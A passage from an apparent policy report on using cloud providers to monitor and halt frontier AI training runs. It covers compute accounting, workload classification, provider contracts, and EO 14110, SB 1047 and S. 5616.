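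Nayara's presence on a sanctions list was enough for Microsoft to cut it off, without any evidence about how it was using the software. A government could likewise stop a developer's training run by putting the developer on such a list, without any technical finding about the run. But Nayara quickly got its service back, which suggests that a provider may reverse a decision based on one jurisdiction's law if the customer can go to court in another.

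The case of Israel's defence ministry is more relevant to AI training, because Microsoft had to work out how a customer was using its computing. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the military intelligence unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, commissioned an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft continued to supply other services to Israel.

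Smith said the investigators had relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and hadn't looked at the ministry's content. They had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. He also acknowledged that the journalists had sources with information Microsoft couldn't get, partly because of its privacy commitments to customers.

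A provider could presumably check an allegation about a training run in a similar way. Its billing records would show how many chips a developer had rented, where and for how long, but not what the model could do or whether the developer had skipped a safety test it had promised to run. Without the journalists' sources, Microsoft might not have known what to look for in its records.

The cut-off may also have come too late to stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. That is about 10,000 times the size of the largest Llama 3 model's weights. A developer that expected a suspension could copy its checkpoints elsewhere long before a seven-week investigation ended, though it would still need another cluster to continue the run.

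### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US defence department pressured Anthropic's suppliers to punish the company, rather than to stop a particular training run. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could endanger military systems. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

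Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors. If they had taken the announcement literally, they would have had to stop both selling Claude and renting chips to Anthropic, and Anthropic would have lost most of its training capacity.

None of the three cloud companies is known to have withdrawn any computing power from Anthropic. The formal notice that Anthropic received several days later was narrower, and Anthropic said it restricted only the use of Claude in work for the department. The cloud companies said they would continue to offer Claude to their other customers, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court. In May, SpaceX, another large military contractor, signed the Colossus agreement.

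The courts initially disagreed on whether to protect Anthropic while its cases were pending. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different procurement law.

The episode is weak evidence of how suppliers would respond to a clear legal order to stop providing compute, because they never received one. It does suggest that they will interpret an ambiguous demand narrowly when they could lose a customer as large as Anthropic. The Commerce Department avoided this problem in June by addressing its order about two Claude models to Anthropic itself.

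### What a provider would risk

Parler was a small customer for Amazon, whereas CoreWeave (2025) puts the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion. A provider often borrows heavily to buy chips for a customer of that size, and it has to repay the loans whether or not anyone is renting the chips. It might eventually rent the cluster to someone else, but few companies need one that large.

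Cutting a customer off immediately costs a provider more than giving notice. Bloomberg reported that the May agreement originally set Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month, and at that rate a 90-day notice period would bring in about $3.75 billion. If SpaceX instead cut off the machines on the first day and Anthropic stopped paying, SpaceX would lose that income until it found another use for the chips, and it might also face a lawsuit.

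A sudden cut-off would also worry the provider's other customers. Developers would have good reason to avoid a provider that had ended someone else's run on a suspicion, or to demand a contract like OpenAI's. The provider would bear all of these costs, while much of the benefit of stopping a dangerous run would go to the public.

Some researchers have proposed a legal duty to enforce, which would weaken some of CoreWeave's reasons not to stop a run. CoreWeave's contract already lets it obey a binding order, so it could stop a run without breaching the agreement, and its competitors would presumably have to obey similar orders. But OpenAI would usually owe nothing for the time its machines were off, so CoreWeave would still have a financial reason to contest the order or comply as slowly as the law allowed.

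## The proposal to make cloud providers monitor and enforce

A legal duty of this kind would require a cloud provider to identify its largest customers, track how much computing power they use, and cut them off in certain circumstances. Microsoft called for identity checks on such customers in 2023. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how a scheme could operate. A year later, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for providers, including enforcement.

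Egan and Heim started from a gap in American export controls. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American cloud provider, which had no duty to check its customers' identities. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals, partly because Chinese customers would then turn to suppliers that the US couldn't monitor. A rental also leaves the supplier with more control than a sale, because a cloud provider already measures how much each customer uses and can end access at any time, while an exporter can't take a chip back.

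They argued that the same checks would support safety rules at home. The government would learn who was training the largest models. If it later made safety standards compulsory, providers could ask for proof of compliance before giving customers access to the chips.

### Checking who the customer is

The scheme is modelled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that require banks to identify their clients. It would apply to customers on course to exceed a compute threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. These customers would have to name their directors and beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it) and explain in general terms what they wanted the computing for. The provider would check the answers against official registers and lists of restricted organisations. It would report high-risk customers to the government,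 such as those whose funding it couldn't trace.

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can see when a customer is approaching the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of it. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access, and the government could direct a provider to pause or end service to anyone who violated the scheme.

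Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases. Most customers use far less computing power than a frontier developer, and anyone who wants thousands of connected chips has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the order well in advance.

Getting providers to comply may be harder. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties under an early-1970s law until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim therefore want rewards for whistleblowers and substantial fines. The fines would have to be much larger than the Bank of Boston's to influence a provider with contracts as large as CoreWeave's.

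### Securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers with airlines, which keep records on passengers, check their identities and refuse boarding to some of them. A provider would have four comparable roles.

As a securer, a cloud provider would protect its buildings, hardware and networks to prevent theft of customers' models. Providers' current security is good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a government, so the researchers propose stricter standards for sites that can train frontier models. Theft would also make a later shutdown less effective, since a provider can't switch off a stolen copy running elsewhere.

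As a record keeper, a cloud provider would store information about its customers and their use of computing power, and give the information to the authorities when the law required. The records would help a government follow trends in AI development and, after an accident, find out who trained the model that caused it. Providers already keep most of this information for billing and maintenance.

As a verifier, a cloud provider would check that customers were who they claimed to be and were using the machines as they had declared. If a law required developers to notify the government before a large training run, the provider could ask for proof of the notification. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky customers and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

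To see how a cloud provider would act as enforcer, suppose a law requires a licence for large training runs, and a developer without one rents 25,000 H100s, claiming that it will use them to serve customers. After some weeks, the provider's measurements look like those of a training run. The provider asks for an explanation and limits the developer's access while it waits, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. If the explanation is unconvincing, the provider shuts down the job or takes away some of the chips, and reports the developer to the regulator. It can restore access once the developer has a licence, or close the account if the developer refuses to apply for one.

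Heim and colleagues list these measures without prescribing an order. A provider could also act on information from law enforcement, even if it had detected nothing itself.

They consider cutting off an account highly feasible, since providers already do this. A provider can't currently stop one model while leaving the customer's other work running unless it looks at the customer's code or data. A provider ordered to stop a single run would have to work out which machines the run was using, get the developer to stop it, or switch off everything the developer rented at the site.

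### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers and read the privacy policies of several to find out what they know about their customers.

| Information | What a provider can learn from it | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, login locations | Who the customer is, unless the details are false | Yes |
| Type and number of chips, and how they are networked | Whether the customer could train a frontier model | Yes, from the order |
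| Chip-hours | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes, from billing |
| Power draw | How hard the machines are working | At some providers |
| Network traffic | Which machines are working together, and perhaps on what kind of job | At some providers |
| Activity inside each chip | How much arithmetic it does, and in which number format | Sometimes, but rarely for bare-metal machines |
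| Code, data and weights | What the customer is training, and on what | No |
| Purpose | What the customer intends to do with the model | Only what the customer declares |

Apart from identity details, the items near the top are the most reliable, because a customer can hardly falsify the number of chips it rents. They are also probably the least contentious. Even CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets CoreWeave collect some usage statistics.

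A provider cannot tell from this information whether a model is dangerous or whether the developer has carried out a required safety test. It could enforce a rule about the size of a run largely from its own records, but to enforce a rule about the model's behaviour it would depend on the developer or a regulator.

### Counting the compute

To calculate how much compute a customer has used, a provider would multiply four numbers, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain:

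compute = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. If a customer runs 25,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, the result is

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 5,184,000 × 25,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At this rate the customer would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, after about 117 days. Egan and Heim's two warnings would come around days 58 and 94.

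The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, but it may have to guess the utilisation. At 30 per cent, the customer uses 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days and reaches the threshold after 156 days. At 50 per cent, it uses 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days and reaches the threshold after 94 days. A wrong guess could therefore shift the estimated date by two months.

The number format matters even more. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a customer that reached 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak would cross 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The assumed peak speed also affects the researchers' own example. Heim and colleagues estimate that about 60,000 H100s running at 34 per cent utilisation would perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which implies a peak of roughly 630 trillion operations a second per chip. At a peak of 989 trillion, the same cluster would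 need only 57 days.

Better measurements would narrow the range. Counters inside each chip record the operations it performs, and power draw gives a rougher indication, but providers have difficulty reading the counters on bare-metal machines. A law could avoid the problem by setting a standard utilisation figure or by using chip-hours as the measure instead.

The total also includes everything else the customer did with the chips. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of its final training, because developers experiment first. A customer that had used 10²⁶ FLOP might have used only a quarter to a half of it for the final training run.

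On the largest clusters, warnings based on accumulated compute come too late to be useful. OpenAI's Abilene campus could reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in under three days at 40 per cent utilisation, and the warning at 80 per cent would come only about 14 hours before that. For such customers, the provider would have to finish its checks before switching on the machines, which Egan and Heim consider realistic because the contracts take so long to negotiate. Heim and colleagues recommend recording both a customer's running total and how fast it can compute, which would identify a cluster like Abilene on its first day.

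### Telling training from other work

A customer using a large amount of computing power might be training a frontier model, serving millions of users or running scientific simulations. Heim and colleagues propose that providers tell these activities apart by their usage patterns, a method they call workload classification. They expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with characteristic traffic between the machines and little communication with the internet.

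A provider would first identify which types of cluster it offers are large enough for frontier training, and monitor only the customers using them. It would then collect measurements from known jobs on those clusters and use them to set simple limits or train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into categories. Customers would declare what they were doing, and the provider would investigate if the classifier's result contradicted the declaration or was inconclusive.

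The most encouraging evidence comes from a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on it were 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. They caution that researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types and sizes of machine, so accuracy could be lower on commercial clusters.

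Even 95 per cent accuracy may not be enough. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them frontier training runs, a classifier that misclassified 5 per cent of each kind would catch nine or ten of the runs but also flag about 50 harmless jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. A provider could reasonably question a customer over such an alarm, but could hardly justify shutting the customer down.

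*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to supervise AI chips, reports that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work. Ansari also found no published study of how often other work would be mistaken for training based on power measurements alone. He rates billing records as ready to use and classification as ready only where customers cooperate. Heim and colleagues expect that disguising a run would make it less efficient, and therefore expensive for a frontier developer, but they don't measure the cost.

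These limits matter less for well-known developers, because a provider already knows that a company like OpenAI trains AI models. The provider would need a classifier mainly to check whether a particular cluster was complying with a pause, or to find an unknown customer training at the same scale.

### Auditing the providers

A government that relied on providers' figures would also have to check them. Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, which examine how much compute each customer has received. They have foreign cloud providers in mind, because the US could let those companies buy American chips on condition that they limit how much compute they sell to non-US customers.

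For each audit, the provider would gather its billing records and the logs showing which machines it had assigned to each customer. It would apply the formula above to every customer, add up the results, and compare the sum with the total chip-hours it had billed. Twice a year it would send the figures and supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, or to an accredited auditor. The audits could be limited to large customers in countries where the US considers misuse likely.

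The researchers qualitatively rate the method as moderately effective, meaning a sophisticated actor could find a way round it. They selected it partly because a government could introduce it within about a year. But no accredited auditors exist for this work yet, and BIS already struggles to carry out its current checks.

A report every six months would usually arrive too late to halt a training run. The customer with 25,000 H100s would cross 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months, and a cluster like Abilene would cross it much sooner. An audit might still discourage a provider from ignoring its daily duties, since a later comparison of bills and logs could reveal the neglect. But the comparison relies on the provider's own documents, which the provider could falsify.

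### Confidentiality and the law

Many customers choose a cloud provider partly because it promises not to look at their work. Developers have more reason to worry when the provider is also a competitor. Anthropic, for example, is unlikely to want Google or Amazon to see in detail how it trains Claude.

Egan and Heim reply that a provider needs only the chip-hours and chip types it already records for billing, and that the scheme would affect very few customers. Their argument is convincing for counting compute, but less so for classifying workloads. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed measurements from individual machines could reveal something about a customer's data. They propose that providers keep most information to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

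Confidential computing might eventually let cloud providers check jobs more closely while seeing less of their customers' code and data. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode in which they can certify a fact about a job while keeping the code and data hidden. A developer could use this mode to prove, for example, that it had run a required safety test. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in commercial use.

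Heim and colleagues conclude that the US would need new legal authority before it could require cloud providers to stop training runs, and that customers should be able to appeal. They point out that the president's emergency economic powers cover dealings with foreigners, so they could support rules for foreign customers but not for American developers. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from domestic companies, but it doesn't provide for continuous supervision. Without new authority, a provider that stopped a run would be in CoreWeave's position, exposed to a claim for breach of contract.

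Competition law is another obstacle. A customer could divide its work among several providers so that none of them saw the whole, and the proposed remedy is for providers to share records. But competitors that exchange information about their customers may violate antitrust law, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or a legal exemption. They see a precedent in cybersecurity, where American regulators have said companies can share information about threats with little risk of an antitrust case.

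One country's rules can also conflict with another's. The European Union's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the US. Heim and colleagues answer that such privacy laws mainly protect individuals, whereas frontier developers are companies. They also suggest that a provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government instead of to the US government. Foreign customers might still prefer a provider outside American jurisdiction. In the long term, the researchers propose that countries agree to apply the same rules, with access to advanced chips as the incentive to join, though they admit that restricting exports could hurt American chip companies.

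### Developers that own their clusters

The proposal works best when the provider is independent of the developer. Google and SpaceXAI train on their own machines, so neither has an outside provider that could report a run or stop it. OpenAI may be in the same position at the campus it has leased from SB Energy.

Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of computing, so that a developer couldn't escape them by claiming to have no customers. They recognise that a company has little reason to report itself, and suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and operating licences that a government could withdraw. They have similar doubts about close partnerships such as Amazon's with Anthropic, in which both companies profit from faster development. Their remedies for this include rules to keep the provider sufficiently independent and limits on such partnerships.

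These measures might work, but they would require the government to supervise the developer directly. Under the cloud provider proposal, an outside company with its own records and the ability to cut off computing power would do much of the monitoring and enforcement. For Google and SpaceXAI, a regulator would need its own inspectors and would still rely on the company to carry out an order to stop. Of the leading developers, Anthropic fits the proposal most closely because it depends on other companies' machines.

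### What a training threshold misses

Egan and Heim designed their threshold for training and explicitly excluded the compute that models use to answer questions or carry out tasks. That omission has become more serious because a developer can improve results without training a new base model, by letting an existing one work longer on each problem or giving it better tools (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). DeepSeek's V3.2, for instance, outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

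Reinforcement learning has contributed to this shift by making models better at using the extra time. It also does not fit neatly into the 2024 proposal, in which Heim and colleagues treated it as one way of refining a finished model with a smaller dataset. They considered classification likely to work for large-scale pretraining and inference, but did not say the same about reinforcement learning, which combines features of both.

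The simplest answer is to count all the compute a customer uses, whatever the job. Heim and colleagues note that a provider can do this without classifying the jobs. A threshold on total use would include reinforcement learning and the experiments that a limit on final training runs does not cover. But it would also include companies that only serve models to many users, and the provider would have to ask each of them what it was doing. Egan and Heim would let the government adjust the threshold as algorithms improve, though a lower threshold would bring in more harmless customers.

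*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the compute thresholds in American and European rules ignore inference, and argues that inference needs its own rules. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the system used more compute for each answer. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster of 25,000 H100s could complete the smaller training run in 28 hours. The provider would have almost no time to intervene, and a government that wanted to limit such a system would have to concentrate on where it ran afterwards.

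Cloud providers could also help oversee deployment, since many of them run finished models for developers and other customers. They could record large deployments and shut them down. Identity checks would be harder than for training, because the provider might receive small automated requests from many users instead of one large contract. If the developer handled those requests itself on rented machines, the provider might know only the developer's name.

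## The first American attempts: Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047

Between October 2023 and December 2024, American officials and legislators drafted several measures that overlapped with these proposals. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers and cluster owners to report to the federal government, but President Donald Trump revoked it after less than 15 months. SB 1047, a California bill, would also have required developers and cluster operators to be able to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

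### What the order required

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that governments used to learn about a new frontier model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them earlier. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) was meant to change that. It covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These are broadly capable models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks. The companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the weights, how they protected the training and the weights from attackers, and the results of their safety tests.

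Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could reach that in 29 days, so the order could have applied to a well-funded biology laboratory as well as large developers.

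Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The requirement covered machines in a single data centre that were connected by links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could together perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The order didn't specify a number format for those operations. In the 16-bit format, reaching 10²⁰ takes about 101,000 H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 would have fallen just below the threshold. In the 8-bit format, about 51,000 would be enough.

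The order required the department to propose regulations for cloud providers. A provider would have to report any foreign customer that used its machines to train a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to check their customers' identities and report such runs too. If a reseller didn't report, the provider would have to stop it from selling the service.

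The provisional criteria for these cloud reports left a gap, because they covered a run only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign customer renting a separate cluster of 25,000 H100s could pass 10²⁶ operations in about 117 days without triggering a report, because the cluster would be too slow to meet the second criterion.

None of this let the government stop a run. Even if a developer reported that its model had helped testers plan a biological attack, the order would still have allowed it to finish training and release the model. Biden described the cloud provisions to Congress as "additional record-keeping and reporting requirements", in a message the U.S. House of Representatives printed as *House Document 118-75*. As a later step, Belfield proposed halting frontier runs that broke the rules, for instance because the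 developer hadn't given notice, with possible sanctions for both the developer and the data centre.

### The proposed rules

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the cloud rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which combined the duties in Biden's order with older ones from Executive Order 13984. Trump signed that order on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers. It was the basis for requiring cloud providers to check the identity of their foreign customers. Biden's order added the reports on training runs.

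The 2021 order also let the commerce secretary bar or restrict the accounts of foreigners who had repeatedly used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of people in a country where many customers did so. BIS would have to investigate first. A ban could have ended a training run, much as Microsoft ended Nayara's email service because of its reading of European sanctions. But the secretary would have needed evidence of malicious cyber activity, and a model's dangerous capabilities would not have been enough. The power didn't apply to American developers.

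Companies had been sceptical since BIS first consulted them in 2021. Some doubted that identity checks would catch skilled attackers, and some expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition of covered services lacked a "coherent and rational scope" and that BIS had misjudged what providers can find out about their customers. The complaint about customer information is more convincing for small accounts opened online than for customers negotiating contracts for thousands of chips. Egan and Heim had wanted to check only the largest customers, whereas BIS proposed to check foreign customers of any size. That presumably made the rule much more expensive without helping it find frontier training runs.

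BIS proposed a second rule, for developers and cluster owners, on 9 September 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The version in the Federal Register (2024) would have required a quarterly report on the past three months and on plans for the next six. The forecast mattered because a cluster as large as OpenAI's at Abilene could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. BIS would normally have known about such a run beforehand, unless the developer decided on it after filing its latest report.

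In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to using computing thresholds to decide who had to report.

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to study whether American industry can support national defence. Its reasons were therefore largely about supply. BIS wanted to know whether the government needed to stimulate the development of certain models and whether the models would be reliable and secure enough for military use. It also wanted to prepare for foreign adversaries misusing them. A law intended to keep defence supplies available was a reasonable basis for collecting this information, but it would have been an awkward basis for ordering a company to stop production.

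### What remained after the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. BIS had finished neither rule, but it had collected the developers' information at least once, through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024. The revocation didn't change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could presumably use the Act to demand similar reports.

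The cloud rule's fate is less clear. The revocation removed the basis for reporting training runs, but apparently not the basis for checking identities, which came from an order Trump issued in 2021. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. BIS seems not to have completed or formally withdrawn it since. In November 2026, the US government addressed foreign customers again with a rule on remote access to AI chips.

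In 2026, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order's cybersecurity provisions expand voluntary oversight but do not require licensing.

### The developer's shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August 2024. The final text used the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, but a "covered model" also had to have used more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. The bill also covered versions fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million of computing.

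The cost test could have excluded some very large runs. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of peak speed in the 16-bit format, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours and cost $140 million, so the model would be covered. The 8-bit format has a higher peak speed, and a run at 40 per cent of that peak would cost $70 million, so the model would not be covered.

Section 22603 required a developer, before it began training, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative, such as a fine-tuned version, that the developer controlled. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, because switching off a model without warning could cause harm if, for example, a hospital or an electricity company depended on it.

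This duty would have changed little for training, since a developer can already stop a run through its scheduler. Stopping every copy of a model would have been harder. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for instance, sell access to Claude through their own platforms, and the bill didn't say whether Anthropic "controlled" those copies. The bill didn't require developers to recall weights that other people had downloaded and were running themselves, which would have been impossible.

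The developer also had to describe in a safety protocol the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. It had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and give the state attorney general the full text on request. From 2026, an independent auditor would check each year whether the developer complied with the section. But the developer would write the conditions itself and could make them very hard to meet.

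SB 1047 prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The prohibition also applied to internal use, such as using the model to write the company's software, but not to training or testing the model. The developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent its models from posing such risks.

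### The cluster operator's duties

Section 22604 imposed separate duties on anyone who operated a computing cluster. Its definition of a cluster resembled the one in Biden's order, with the same threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, but the machines didn't have to be in a single data centre. They didn't have to be in California either, though the state might have had difficulty enforcing the section against an out-of-state company.

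The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what business purpose it had, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator had to repeat these checks each time the customer came back for a similar amount. It also had to log the internet addresses from which the customer managed the machines, keep records of its checks for seven years, and show them to the attorney general on request. Unlike the federal proposals, the section covered American customers as well as foreign ones.

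The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models". The final text would therefore have covered finished models serving the public from rented machines, as well as training runs. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version mentions only training. Even a provider of bare-metal machines could probably have complied, since it can still switch the servers off.

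The bill didn't say how quickly a customer's machines had to be able to train a covered model to count as "sufficient". At 40 per cent of peak speed, even 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in eight years. The bill might also have exempted an operator with 60,000 H100s, because its cluster was below 10²⁰ operations a second in the 16-bit format, even though a customer could have used it to reach 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

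SB 1047 required operators to be able to shut a customer down, but it named no danger that would oblige them to do so and no official who could simply order it. The attorney general could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction, so a judge might have ordered a developer that broke the law to stop. That order might not have allowed an operator with a contract like CoreWeave's to cut the developer off, since CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI only if the order expressly requires it. The bill also didn't protect an operator from a customer's claim for damages if the operator shut the customer down on its own suspicion.

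The penalties for operators who ignored these duties were also small. The maximum was $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. In 1985 the Bank of Boston paid a penalty ten times the maximum for a first violation, before adjusting for inflation. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have had to pay 10 per cent of the model's computing cost. For Grok 4, which cost an estimated $490 million, that would be about $49 million, almost a thousand times an operator's maximum penalty for a first violation.

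Google, and xAI at its own sites, have no outside operator, so SB 1047 would have depended on the developer's own duty, the auditor and the courts.

### The arguments and the veto

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, SB 1047's co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. Some technology companies and labour organisations supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and a coalition of industry associations opposed it. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry and a dispute over whether the bill would save lives or crush progress in AI. Because the leading developers were in California and no federal law existed, the bill would in effect have set a national standard.

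Supporters answered that the law would affect few companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He pointed out that its main duties applied only to companies that spent at least $100 million training a model, spent $10 million modifying such a model, or rented out a very large cluster. On the underlying disagreement, a later analysis for the California Assembly quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless, but a government that waits for stronger evidence may be unprepared if AI suddenly becomes more capable.

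In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

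The objection about size has become stronger since then, because developers can now get more out of a smaller model by letting it work longer on each problem. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by having a state agency update the 10²⁶ threshold every year from 2027. But the agency couldn't have lowered the $100 million cost test, so models that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law however capable they became. Still, if small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to add rules for them rather than to leave the largest models without any.

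The objection about use is weaker for the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to summarise documents.

Neither objection has much to do with cluster operators. Newsom mentions companies that provide computing power once, in his summary of the bill, and says nothing about the shutdown duties. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the bill would have required companies to be able to turn off models they directly controlled, but cites no objection from Newsom to that requirement. The veto is therefore poor evidence that a narrower law limited to shutdown would also fail. Such a law would need a size threshold, because an operator can tell how much computing power a customer uses but not how dangerous the customer's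 model is.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, responded that the companies building this technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to the trade publication Legal Dive.

### A Senate bill to block deployment

In December 2024 the Republican senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both sides of the Senate introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release. The office could have prohibited a model's deployment if the developer hadn't done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have faced up to ten years in prison.

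This power could stop deployment but not training. The bill defined deployment as giving people access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a developer could have continued to train a prohibited model and let its own staff use it. The developer could also have kept training during the review, which could take up to 90 days.

S. 5616 defined a "covered data centre" as a set of machines in one place that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, the same figure as in Biden's order and SB 1047. Abilene has roughly ten times that capacity. Owners would have had to report only their name and the site's location, whereas Biden's order had also required the cluster's computing power. Because the definition refers to machines, the duty at Abilene would probably have fallen on Oracle, which owns the chips, rather than on Crusoe. Neither company would have had to tell the government who used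 the chips or for what.

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to report a large cluster | Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed it | Nobody | Its owner |
| Customers whose identity cloud providers had to check | Foreign customers of foreign resellers | Any customer able to train a covered model | Foreign customers |
| Who had to be able to shut a model down | Nobody | The developer and the cluster operator | Nobody |
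| Who could stop training | Nobody | Possibly a court, after a violation | Nobody expressly |
| Who could stop deployment | Nobody | Possibly a court, after a violation | The new federal office |

S. 5616 would also have applied its identity checks to companies that sold AI chips. They would have had to record who owned each foreign buyer and where the buyer planned to use the chips. A company that broke any of the bill's rules could have been fined up to $1 million a day, which would have given data-centre owners a much stronger reason to comply than SB 1047's penalties. The bill had no time to advance because that Congress ended about two weeks after it was introduced.

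### The state laws that followed

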